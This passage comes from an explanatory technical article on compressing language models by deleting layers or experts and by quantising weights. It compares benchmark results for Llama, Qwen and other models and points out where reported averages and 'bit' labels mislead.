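The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues compute it at the last token of each text, the only one whose vector depends on the whole text, and average it over many texts. They then delete the block of n layers with the smallest distance. Men and colleagues score each layer separately, over all tokens, with a measure they call Block Influence:

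BI = 1 − average of ( x(l) · x(l+1) / (‖x(l)‖ × ‖x(l+1)‖) )

If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 2, the stream turns by 26.6 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.148 and a Block Influence of 0.106. If the stream has length 10, the same addition turns it by only 5.7 degrees, and the scores are 0.032 and 0.005.

Both measures show how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, but not how much that change matters for a task. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, a 2026 paper mainly about vision models, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the calibration objective, so a layer that is redundant for one purpose may be necessary for another.

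The last layer is an exception to the rule that late layers matter least. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention gave 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward block gave 12.35. They suggest that the feed-forward block effectively belongs to the step that turns the vector into token scores.

Other studies also found that attention is often dispensable. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing up to eight attention layers usually lowered accuracy on classification and question-answering tests by less than six percentage points. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. The heads that were safest to remove directed most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, and they were concentrated in the deeper layers.

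### Self-repair

A model may also tolerate the loss of a useful component. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Rushing and colleagues in which later components compensated for removed ones, such as attention heads. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from redundancy because the later components change what they do in response to the loss.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token and later layers add 1, for a total of 3. If the head is removed and the later layers then add 2.2, the logit falls by only 0.8. Someone who measured only the output would underestimate the head's normal contribution.

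Ma and colleagues suggest that self-repair might make some models more robust and help to explain why structured pruning works, but they do not measure it. Deleting single layers shows that self-repair has limits. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Removing early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama, among others, made little difference. Other deletions caused steep falls in mathematics and coding scores, even though every later layer was intact and could in principle have compensated. The last layer has no later layers to compensate for its loss, which fits the jump in perplexity that Men and colleagues found when they removed it.

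### The 2024 results

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As they removed more, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came when they had removed 45–55% of layers in the Llama 2 family, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family.

These figures include a repair step called healing. It uses QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by storing the model's weights at 4 bits and training only small added matrices. Healing on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text raised MMLU accuracy modestly and made the choice of layers less important. Deleting the deepest layers except the last did badly without healing, but nearly matched the angle-based method with it.

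Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of each model's parameters without retraining. They tested the models on MMLU and on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article:

| Model | MMLU, intact | MMLU, pruned | XSum, intact | XSum, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.4 | 44.0 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.9 | 45.8 | 20.8 | 0.04 |
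| Baichuan2-13B | 59.5 | 52.1 | 25.0 | 15.1 |

(For the pruned Llama-2-13B, their introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2 instead of 54.7.) After pruning, Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its exam score but lost the ability to write a summary. Men and colleagues acknowledge this among their limitations, but their main claim is that models keep about 90% of their performance. That figure averages 13 tests, and the intact Llama-2-7B was already guessing on some of them. It scored 33.0% on a three-option test and 50.0% on a two-option one, so pruning could not be expected to lower those scores.

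Perplexity did reveal the damage in this case, rising from 8.0 to 40.8 when 9 of the 32 layers were deleted from a quantised copy of Llama-2-7B, while MMLU accuracy went from 43.2% to 43.4%. After healing, perplexity can miss damage that MMLU reveals. Gromov and colleagues found that the error of healed models in predicting web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Fine-tuning on web text had restored the models' ability to predict web text but not their ability to answer questions.

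Gromov and colleagues also found that pruning hurt some tasks more than others. In Llama-2-70B, removing any number of layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU accuracy stayed flat, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They concluded that deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. The MMLU comparison is weak support for this, because the intact model scored only about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it.

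### How much a pruned model can recover

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much of this loss a developer could repair with a single 80-gigabyte processor. They removed about a quarter of the layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They chose layers by Block Influence, by position from the end, or by repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal lowered a benchmark score least.

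To recover lost performance, the researchers had the intact model answer a large set of prompts, then fine-tuned the pruned model on those answers with QLoRA. This worked much better than training on the answers supplied with the dataset. After this training, Llama with layers chosen for removal by Block Influence kept an average of 63% of its original score on four generative tests, up from 32%.

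The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept with Block Influence and about 90,000 prompts from the Dolci dataset. The classification column averages seven tests in which the model chooses from given answers. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test the ability to write short programs.

| Model | Classification | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
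| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |

Part of the gap arises because guessing earns marks only on the classification tests. After correction for chance, Llama keeps about 84% of its average classification score and Qwen about 63%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Classification also did not hold up everywhere. Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from about 74% to 40%, which erased more than two thirds of its margin above chance.

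Shrestha and colleagues then tried what they regarded as a more favourable setting, training all the weights of each pruned model on nearly 54,000 worked answers to GSM8K's own training problems. Llama reached 51.5% on the GSM8K test, down from 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, down from 89.4%, and Mistral reached 11.3%, down from 46.1%.

This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. Training on general prompts, which took fewer resources, had brought Llama to 60.1% and Mistral to 18.2%, so the recipe that was supposed to favour recovery did worse for those two models. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the general training raised Mistral further, to 28.5%, but its score fell with longer training. Shrestha and colleagues say their experiments do not show that full recovery is impossible.

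### Lost arithmetic and mismatched brackets

Some of the errors were in basic arithmetic. A pruned model wrongly gave 32 × 6 as 364 and 364 × 7 as 2,448 when calculating how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from the ability to write a long answer. They gave the models problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy across three model families to 29%. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. Llama, one of the least affected, ended near 50%, down from 60% when intact.

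Programs failed in a similar way. A pruned model might open an index with a square bracket and close it with a round one, which makes the whole program invalid. Deleting only layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased such mismatches. Unbalanced brackets and undefined variables persisted after fine-tuning. They were more common on MBPP+, which supplies only a description of the program, than on HumanEval+, which supplies the opening lines.

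Repetitive or incoherent text does not explain these failures. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text after losing layers around those whose removal hurt mathematics and coding most. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made its output much more repetitive but did not lower its scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself.

Much longer training did not necessarily bring these skills back. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further with their own method, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the original model's scores. On single-digit arithmetic, the intact Llama scored 58% and the pruned model 13%, and the fine-tuning did not close the gap.

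Shrestha and colleagues call this case suggestive because Minitron lost a different number of layers from their own pruned models, and its developers chose those layers and trained the model differently. The developers also report better results after further training stages that included mathematics and code. The case shows that nearly 100 billion tokens of imitation can leave basic arithmetic impaired, but not that a different training programme would also fail.

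Lighter pruning gives a better trade-off between quality and speed. With only two layers removed, Llama and Qwen kept roughly 85–90% of their generative scores and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast.

### Why multiple-choice scores hid the loss

In the usual multiple-choice test, the evaluator supplies the candidate answers, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each candidate's tokens, and counts the question as correct if the right candidate has the highest total. The model doesn't write any text. Pruning can change these probabilities a good deal without changing the order of the candidates.

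When a model generates an answer, one error can ruin everything that follows. If such errors are independent and occur once per 1,000 tokens on average, the model completes 82% of 200-token solutions without one. At one per 100 tokens, it completes 13%. A loss of precision too small to change the ranking of four candidate answers can therefore still make a calculation fail.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) cites a direct comparison by Wen and colleagues. For 12% of English questions and 34–50% of questions in other languages, pruned models recognised the right answer among several options but failed to produce it.

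Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on the single-digit test, which requires only one token. Whether a multiple-choice score conceals damage depends on what the questions cover as well as how evaluators score them. Most of the classification tests test knowledge or common sense, and few require exact calculation or bracket matching. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, but Gromov and colleagues found that its scores fell from the first layers removed.

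### Removing experts

In mixture-of-experts models, whole experts can also be removed. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer, and its router picks eight for each token. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. Removing half of them saves a lot of memory without reducing the number of layers.

The obvious candidates are the experts that the router picks least often, but a rarely used expert may be essential when its turn comes. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score expert j by

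S(j) = average of g(j) × ‖f(j)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

where f(j) is the expert's output and g(j) is the weight the router gives it. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 0.1, and another handles 10 tokens with an average of 2. A count of use would delete the second expert. REAP gives them scores of 0.1 and 2 and deletes the first.

An alternative is to merge similar experts by averaging them. Lasby and colleagues argue that this causes an error which no choice of average can remove. For experts i and j, the squared error on a token is approximately

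(g(i) + g(j))² × (r − α)² × ‖f(i) − f(j)‖²

Here r is expert i's share of the pair's combined router weight on that token, and α is its fixed share in the merged expert. If the router uses a 90:10 mix for some tokens and 10:90 for others, α = 0.5 is off by 0.4 on all of them. Deleting an expert causes an error only on tokens that would have used it, and the router can still weight the remaining experts independently.

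Lasby and colleagues tested REAP without any retraining. Scores are percentages:

| Model | Test | Intact | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| | Mathematics | 88.7 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Code | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | Code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
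| | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Unlike layer pruning, expert pruning left code scores nearly intact and reduced multiple-choice scores most. The results depended greatly on how the experts were selected. When Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the least-used half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts, its code score fell to 1.0%.

Calibration text mattered as much. The code results come from models calibrated on code. When models were calibrated on general web text instead, code accuracy collapsed, and some pruned models produced no coherent output. Web text raised multiple-choice scores only slightly, so calibrating on code explains little of the loss in those scores. More likely, they fell because general-knowledge questions draw on many subjects, and deleting half the experts is bound to reduce accuracy on some of them.

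A pruned model that does well on code benchmarks can still do badly on other writing tasks. Rasymas and Kvedaras applied REAP to a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, calibrating on conversations from their employer, the web-hosting company Hostinger. They tested the model on five of the company's tasks, with 2,000 examples each. With half the experts removed, it kept 99.1% of its average score on the three classification and extraction tasks, but 70.3% on the two writing tasks. With a quarter removed, it kept 93.6% on the writing tasks.

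In one writing task, which asked for a complete marketing email in HTML, removing half the experts lowered the average score from 70.2 to 45.3 out of 100. About 92% of the loss came from emails that failed a basic requirement, such as valid formatting or a layout that fits a phone screen. Emails that met every requirement scored almost as well as before (76.5, down from 79.2). The number of answers that ran until they hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000.

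The other task was to describe an internet domain name in a requested language. The acceptance rate fell from 98.2% to 96.8% in English and from 92.6% to 66.0% in other languages, partly because the model copied the prompt's English opening words without translating them. The data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same examples.

The model's answers changed even on tasks that seemed unharmed. With a quarter of the experts removed, accuracy in sorting products into shop categories fell by only one percentage point, but 4.8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right. The pruned model chose the same category as the original only 78% of the time.

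### Adding layers

Ma and colleagues list layer expansion in their abstract among the operations that often cause model hemorrhage, but their experiments do not test it. Their discussion of growth relies on other researchers' comparisons of separately trained models. For example, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most tasks after training on more data. This is evidence about how to divide a training budget between size and data, but it does not show what inserting a layer does to a finished model.

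Adding a layer need not harm the model at first. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a new layer that outputs zero leaves every prediction unchanged. Damage would have to come from a non-zero output or from later training.

Men and colleagues added new components only to a model they had already pruned. They replaced the layers they had deleted from Llama-2-7B with small feed-forward modules and retrained the model. Its average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the intact model, and its XSum score rose from 0.7 to 4.9. Because they both added the modules and retrained the model, the result does not isolate the effect of the modules.

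## Quantising Qwen models from 16 bits down to 1

Quantisation keeps every weight and layer but stores the weights less precisely. On Llama-2-7B, it did less harm than pruning and saved more memory. Ma and colleagues used GPTQ, a common method, to store each weight in 4 bits. This cut the weights' size by about three quarters and raised perplexity by about 5%. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT had raised it by 19%. Most models still work well at 4 bits, but below that, small models tend to fail sooner than large ones. Published results are hard to compare because a build labelled "2-bit" or "1-bit" often uses far more bits per weight than that.

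### Rounding with a scale and a zero point

A 16-bit weight is usually a floating-point number, which keeps a fixed number of significant figures. As Rose (2026), in *Quantization from the ground up*, shows, the gaps between such numbers are narrow near zero and wide further out. The simplest low-bit formats use evenly spaced values instead. With b bits there are 2^b of them, and the quantiser spreads them over the range of the weights:

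s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

z = round( −smallest weight / s )

q = round( w / s ) + z

w′ = s × (q − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values. The zero point z is the whole number that stands for a weight of zero. The file stores q, a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1, and the model computes with w′ in place of the original weight w.

The four weights −0.30, −0.08, 0.12 and 0.45 span a range of 0.75, so at 4 bits the scale is 0.05 and the zero point is 6. The weight 0.12 is 2.4 steps from zero, which rounds to 2. The file stores 2 + 6 = 8, and the model reads it back as 0.10. At 2 bits the scale is 0.25, and the only available values are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.50.

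Now add an outlier of 5.70. The scale has to stretch to cover it, to 0.40 at 4 bits and 2.0 at 2 bits:

| Original | 4 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits with outlier | 2 bits with outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5.70 | – | – | 5.60 | 6.00 |

The outlier has an error of 2% at 4 bits and 5% at 2 bits. Preserving it rounds two of the other four weights to zero at 4 bits, and all four at 2 bits.

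### Groups, GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

The simplest remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. One 16-bit scale per 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight. One per 32 weights adds 0.5 bits, which increases storage by an eighth for 4-bit weights and a quarter for 2-bit weights.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column. After each column, it compensates for the error by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded, using the same matrix H and formula as SparseGPT. It puts the rounding error in the formula where SparseGPT puts the whole weight, since deleting a weight amounts to rounding it to zero.

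In the earlier pruning example, the weights were 0.5 and 0.2, the second input was ten times as large as the first, and H had rows (1, 8) and (8, 100). Rounding the first weight to 0.4 and leaving the second unchanged gives a squared error of 0.01. GPTQ raises the second weight by 0.1 × 8 / 100, from 0.2 to 0.208, which reduces the squared error to 0.0036. This small change is enough because the second input is so large. GPTQ then rounds the second weight too, and adjusts the weights in later columns to compensate for the new error.

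The method takes little enough computation to be practical for very large models. Ma and colleagues cite a run that quantised OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, in 4.2 hours on a single graphics processor. A hobbyist can quantise smaller models at home. In *Qwen3.8-27B-GPTQ-Int4*, bernhardbrieger describes quantising a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with one 32-gigabyte graphics card.

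AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It multiplies such a weight by a factor before rounding and divides the matching input by the same factor, so the product changes only by the rounding error. Suppose 0.12 in the group of four above multiplies a large input. Rounding it directly gives 0.10, an error of 0.02. Doubling it first gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25. Because the input is halved, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.125, and the error is only 0.005. The step stays at 0.05 because doubling 0.12 doesn't move either end of the group's range. Doubling 0.45 would widen the range and make the rounding coarser for every other weight.

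AWQ and GPTQ can be used together. *Qwen3.8 27B INT4 AWQ GPTQ* describes a 4-bit build that first rescales the weights, as in AWQ, and then applies GPTQ, calibrating on 924 passages of code, mathematics, science, conversation and multilingual text. Dividing the layer's inputs to compensate for the rescaling takes no extra time, because the quantiser can fold the division into the preceding normalisation step.

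GGUF is a file format, not a rounding method. It belongs to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and it allows a different precision for each weight matrix. Piotr Migdał has tested many GGUF builds in blog posts for the software company Quesma. Migdał, in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, sorts their names into families:

- Q4_0 and Q4_1 are the oldest and round each weight to the nearest value.
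- Names with a K, such as Q4_K_M, store weights in small blocks with a shared scale. The last letter (S, M or L) shows how many matrices stay at higher precision.
- Names that begin with IQ use a codebook, a fixed list of permitted values, and an estimate of how important each weight is.
- Names that begin with UD come from the company Unsloth, which checks which matrices are most sensitive and gives them more bits.

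Giving more bits to the sensitive matrices helps mostly when the model must be small. *Qwen3.8 27B APEX GGUF* compares a sensitivity-based allocation with a flat one by their KL divergence from the 16-bit model. The sensitivity-based build's divergence was 25% lower at about 13.5 gigabytes and 22% lower at 10.8 gigabytes. At 17.6 gigabytes, flat allocation has a divergence of only 0.0099, which leaves little room for improvement. *Qwen3.8-27B · GSQ-RCO GGUFs* uses a gradient-based search to pick a format for every matrix within a size limit.

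### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Ma and colleagues tested GGUF builds of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in seven sizes. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent, with each build listed under its nominal precision. The last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy at 8 bits that each model kept at 2 bits.

| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Kept at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.1 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.1 | – |
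| 1.5 billion | 59.8 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 31.5 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 66.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 60% |
| 7 billion | 68.3 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 54% |
| 14 billion | 78.4 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 73.1 | 90% |
| 32 billion | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 72.3 | 82% |
| 72 billion | 84.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 96% |

No model lost more than 1.5 points between 8 and 4 bits. Rose tells readers to expect a 5–10% loss in accuracy from shrinking a model to a quarter of its size, which is pessimistic for these models on this exam. Ma and colleagues place a critical threshold at 3 bits, below which losses accelerate. That fits the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models well, but not the largest, which scored 81.9% at 3 bits, 81.8% at 2 bits and 77.6% in a build labelled "1-bit".

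The 0.5-billion-parameter model appears unaffected because its score at 16 bits was already below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored exactly 23.1% at five of the seven precisions tested, so it may have been choosing the same option letter nearly every time. It can answer questions, since it got 61% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Differences of two or three points in this table mean little. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% at 4 bits, 67.5% at 5, 70.2% at 6 and 68.3% at 8, and rounding doesn't explain why 5 bits would be worse than 4. Its 3-bit score is half a point above its 8-bit score, but this isn't evidence that 3 bits is better. The 20-point drop to 48.2% is much too large to be this kind of noise.

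Ma and colleagues report that 2-bit models preserve 91.4% of baseline performance "across all metrics". The MMLU scores don't support this. At 2 bits, the seven models kept an average of 82% of their 8-bit scores, including 100% for the model that scored at chance level. The other six average 67% after correction for chance. Retention on the two ARC science tests is much closer to the claim, averaging 91% and 93%. But the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models score 100% on ARC-Easy at every precision from 2 to 8 bits, so that test is too easy to show damage to them.

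The average may also include models outside this table, such as versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues' example of these, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, kept 87–90% on the three measures they quote, also below 91.4%. Whichever models it includes, the average is a poor guide to individual models when one keeps 96% of its above-chance accuracy and another 19%.

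For the same amount of memory, a smaller model at moderate precision can score higher than a larger one compressed to very few bits. The 2-bit build of the 7-billion model takes 2.78 gigabytes and scores 48.2%, while the 6-bit build of the 3-billion model takes 2.79 gigabytes and scores 65.6%. Similarly, the "1-bit" build of the 72-billion model takes 23.7 gigabytes and scores 77.6%, while the 32-billion model at 5 bits takes 22 gigabytes and scores 82.4%. With more moderate compression, the larger model can do better. The 32-billion model at 3 bits takes 15.0 gigabytes and scores 81.4%, three points more than the 14-billion model at 8 bits, which takes 15.7 gigabytes.

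Using fewer bits doesn't reliably make a model faster. Ma and colleagues measured 1,439 tokens per second for the 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits and 520 at 8 bits, but the 72-billion-parameter model was slower at 2 bits (100 tokens per second) than at 8 bits (177). Migdał found little difference in generation speed on an Apple laptop, and points out that the program has to unpack the weights to 16 bits before multiplying.

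### How many bits a "1-bit" model stores

The label on a GGUF file refers to the format of some of its matrices. Others use more bits per weight, and the scales also take up space. The actual average number of bits per parameter is the file size in bits divided by the number of parameters.

The "1-bit" file of Qwen2.5-72B is 23.7 gigabytes for about 72.7 billion parameters, or 2.6 bits per weight. The "2-bit" file of Qwen2.5-7B is 2.78 gigabytes for about 7.6 billion parameters, or 2.9 bits per weight. At nearly the same actual precision, the 72-billion model kept 89% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy and the 7-billion model kept 54%. Matching the models by actual precision rather than by label gives stronger evidence that size helps a model withstand quantisation.

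The smallest model's label is the most misleading. Its "2-bit" file is 0.41 gigabytes and its 16-bit file is 1.27, so the "2-bit" file uses about 5.2 bits per weight. The same calculation gives 3.3 for the 1.5-billion model. Perplexity rose by 9% in the smallest model and by 52% in the 1.5-billion one, but this doesn't show that the smallest model withstands 2-bit storage best, because it was not stored in 2 bits. Some of the file sizes are doubtful, since Ma and colleagues list the 72-billion model's 5-bit file as slightly smaller than its 4-bit one, but an error of that size would not explain the difference between 2 and 5 bits.

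Labels also account for much of the strangest result in Ma and colleagues' quantisation tests. These are their perplexities for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 5.47 | 5.75 | 7.58 | 1,784 |
| AWQ | – | 5.60 | 6.24 | – |
| GGUF | 5.40 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.86 |

At 2 bits, the GPTQ model has collapsed, with a perplexity of 1,784, while the GGUF model has barely changed, at 5.86. But GPTQ normally gives every weight it quantises the same number of bits, so its 2-bit build holds little more than 2 bits per weight, whereas the GGUF file held about 3 if it resembled the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

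It is therefore fairer to compare GGUF's 5.86 with the 3-bit column, where GPTQ has 7.58 and AWQ 6.24. GGUF's score is still the best of the three, 23% below GPTQ's and 6% below AWQ's. Mixed precision may explain the remaining gap, and part of it may come from the test software, because the methods' scores differ slightly even at 8 bits. The comparison does not show that GGUF makes true 2-bit storage nearly harmless.

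How much quantisation degrades a model depends on the model as well as the method. Ma and colleagues applied GPTQ to five other models of about 7 billion parameters. Mistral-7B hardly changed at 4 bits, and three others got slightly worse, but Orca2-7B got much worse.

### Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026

*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) tested a much stronger model than Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, and used harder benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. IFBench uses about 300 prompts to check whether a model follows precise instructions. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer over many turns.

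Each build's bits per weight follow from comparing its file with the 16-bit one:

| Build | Size | Bits per weight | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 29 GB | 8.4 | no clear change | no change | not run |
| Q4_K_M | 17 GB | 4.9 | no clear change | no change | no clear change |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | slightly lower | no change | noticeably lower |
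| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | at or below guessing | unusable | unusable |

The 16-bit model reproduced the published results on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, which makes a mistake in the set-up less likely. Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the model, reports 89.2% on GPQA Diamond and 79.5% on IFBench.

These tests cannot reliably detect small losses. For a score of 89.2% on 198 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 93%. On IFBench it is roughly five points either way, and on Terminal-Bench a pass rate of 70% would have an interval from 60% to 79%. Migdał uses intervals of this kind and calls them very conservative for comparing runs, since every build is tested on the same questions. Many tasks are so easy or so hard that the outcome never varies, and only the rest add noise. The result supports the claim that the damage at 4 bits is small, but 89 tasks are still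 too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

On GPQA Diamond, the amount of reasoning changed the score far more than quantising the model to as few as 4 bits. Migdał ran the model at three effort settings, and it did best at the highest, which used around 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that both builds solved, the 2-bit build took as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more text. For the 1-bit build, longer reasoning lowered the score.

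Nobody can repeat most of this test exactly, because Unsloth replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files on 19 August 2026, a week before Migdał published. The 1-bit files came from a newer version of Unsloth's method than the rest, so the 1-bit and 2-bit models differ in method as well as precision.

The 1-bit result seems to contradict the one for Qwen2.5-72B, which still scored 77.6% on MMLU in a build also labelled 1-bit. However, the two results come from different tests and model sizes, and the Qwen2.5-72B build stores 2.6 bits per weight, while the other stores 1.8. GPTQ also destroyed Llama-2-7B at a true precision near 2 bits. A minimum usable precision somewhere between 2 and 2.6 bits per weight would fit all three results.

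*Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, published in the newsletter The Kaitchup, covers a compressed version of Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. Most weights in this version can only be −1, 0 or +1. Compression shrank the file from about 800 gigabytes to 94, or 1.9 bits per weight, and raised the error rate on benchmarks by about 18%. If the original had got 20% of the questions wrong, the compressed version would get about 24% wrong. The test used 750 questions, only 50 of them from GPQA Diamond. The result surprised the tester, who ran the test again with other settings and got a similar result.

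A 27-billion-parameter model was useless at 1.8 bits, while a model fifteen times the size degraded modestly at 1.9 bits. The number of bits at which a model collapses therefore depends at least on its size, and probably also on the quantisation method and on how the model's knowledge is spread among its weights. The next section discusses why a 2-bit model fails internally.

### Losing obscure facts before common ones

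Migdał had earlier tested Qwen3.6 27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B, in much greater detail. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 16-bit model solved 85. Of the two builds with a "3" in their labels, Q3_K_M solved 88 and Q3_K_S solved 65. Their files are 13.8 and 12.6 gigabytes, or about 4.0 and 3.7 bits per weight. The 23-problem gap between them is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. All the builds with a mean KL divergence below 0.05 scored close to the 16-bit model, and all those above 0.08 did worse.

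Results were similar for creative work. Migdał asked each build for five drawings of a pelican on a bicycle and had another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, compare them in pairs with their sources hidden. Gemini could not reliably distinguish builds of 4 bits or more. The smallest 2-bit build lost about 19 of every 20 comparisons with an average build.

A time limit can completely hide the effect of precision. Terminal-Bench produced only noise on Qwen3.6 because many tasks hit the 900-second limit while the model was still reasoning. For Qwen3.8, Migdał raised the limit to three hours, and the loss at 2 bits became visible.

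In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał found that Qwen3.6 27B lost its recall of the most obscure facts first as it was quantised to fewer bits. He put 1,400 trivia questions to 55 builds of the model, at seven levels of obscurity ranging from the strait between Sicily and mainland Italy to the opening year of a small bridge in Catalonia. The 16-bit model got 99.5% right at the easiest level, 38% at the fourth and 4% at the last. Builds above 20 gigabytes, which use at least 5 bits, matched its overall accuracy. Accuracy dropped among the 3-bit builds and fell faster among the 2-bit ones.

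Accuracy fell nearly linearly as KL divergence rose (correlation −0.98). This is consistent with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that KL can't rank the builds closest to the original. Migdał's builds range from almost no divergence to about 0.3, and the badly damaged ones at the high end produce most of the correlation.

Trivia is a harsher test of a quantised model than reasoning because a model can often find another way to solve a mathematics problem but cannot work out the year a bridge opened. Migdał suggests that this is why users complain about compressed models that do well on benchmarks. A programming library has thousands of arbitrary names and version-specific quirks, and a model that has lost them must look them up or get them wrong. The difficulty of a reasoning test also matters, and The Kaitchup considers GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench especially sensitive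 to quantisation.

### Different answers with the same score

A 4-bit version can match the original model's score on Terminal-Bench without solving the same tasks, because the tasks it newly solves can offset those it newly fails. In multiple-choice tests that Dutta and colleagues ran in 2024, answers switched between right and wrong most often where the model had given its top choices nearly equal probabilities.

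In Qwen3.8 27B, the effect of quantisation on individual tokens also depends on the model's confidence. *Qwen3.8 27B INT4 AWQ GPTQ* compares Qwen's own 8-bit release with the 16-bit model over 142,727 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The two had the same top choice for the next token 96.15% of the time. They disagreed 22.7% of the time when the 16-bit model's top choices were nearly tied, but only 0.08% of the time when it was certain.

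A disagreement rate of about 4% per token is enough to change almost every long answer. If the disagreements were independent, the two models would prefer the same token at every position in fewer than one in a thousand 200-token passages. Yet in Migdał's tests a different 8-bit build scored about as well as the original. Most of the changed tokens must therefore be harmless, such as one synonym for another or a different order of steps, but a few turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The disagreement rate doesn't show how many are of each kind, which is why Migdał tests on tasks.

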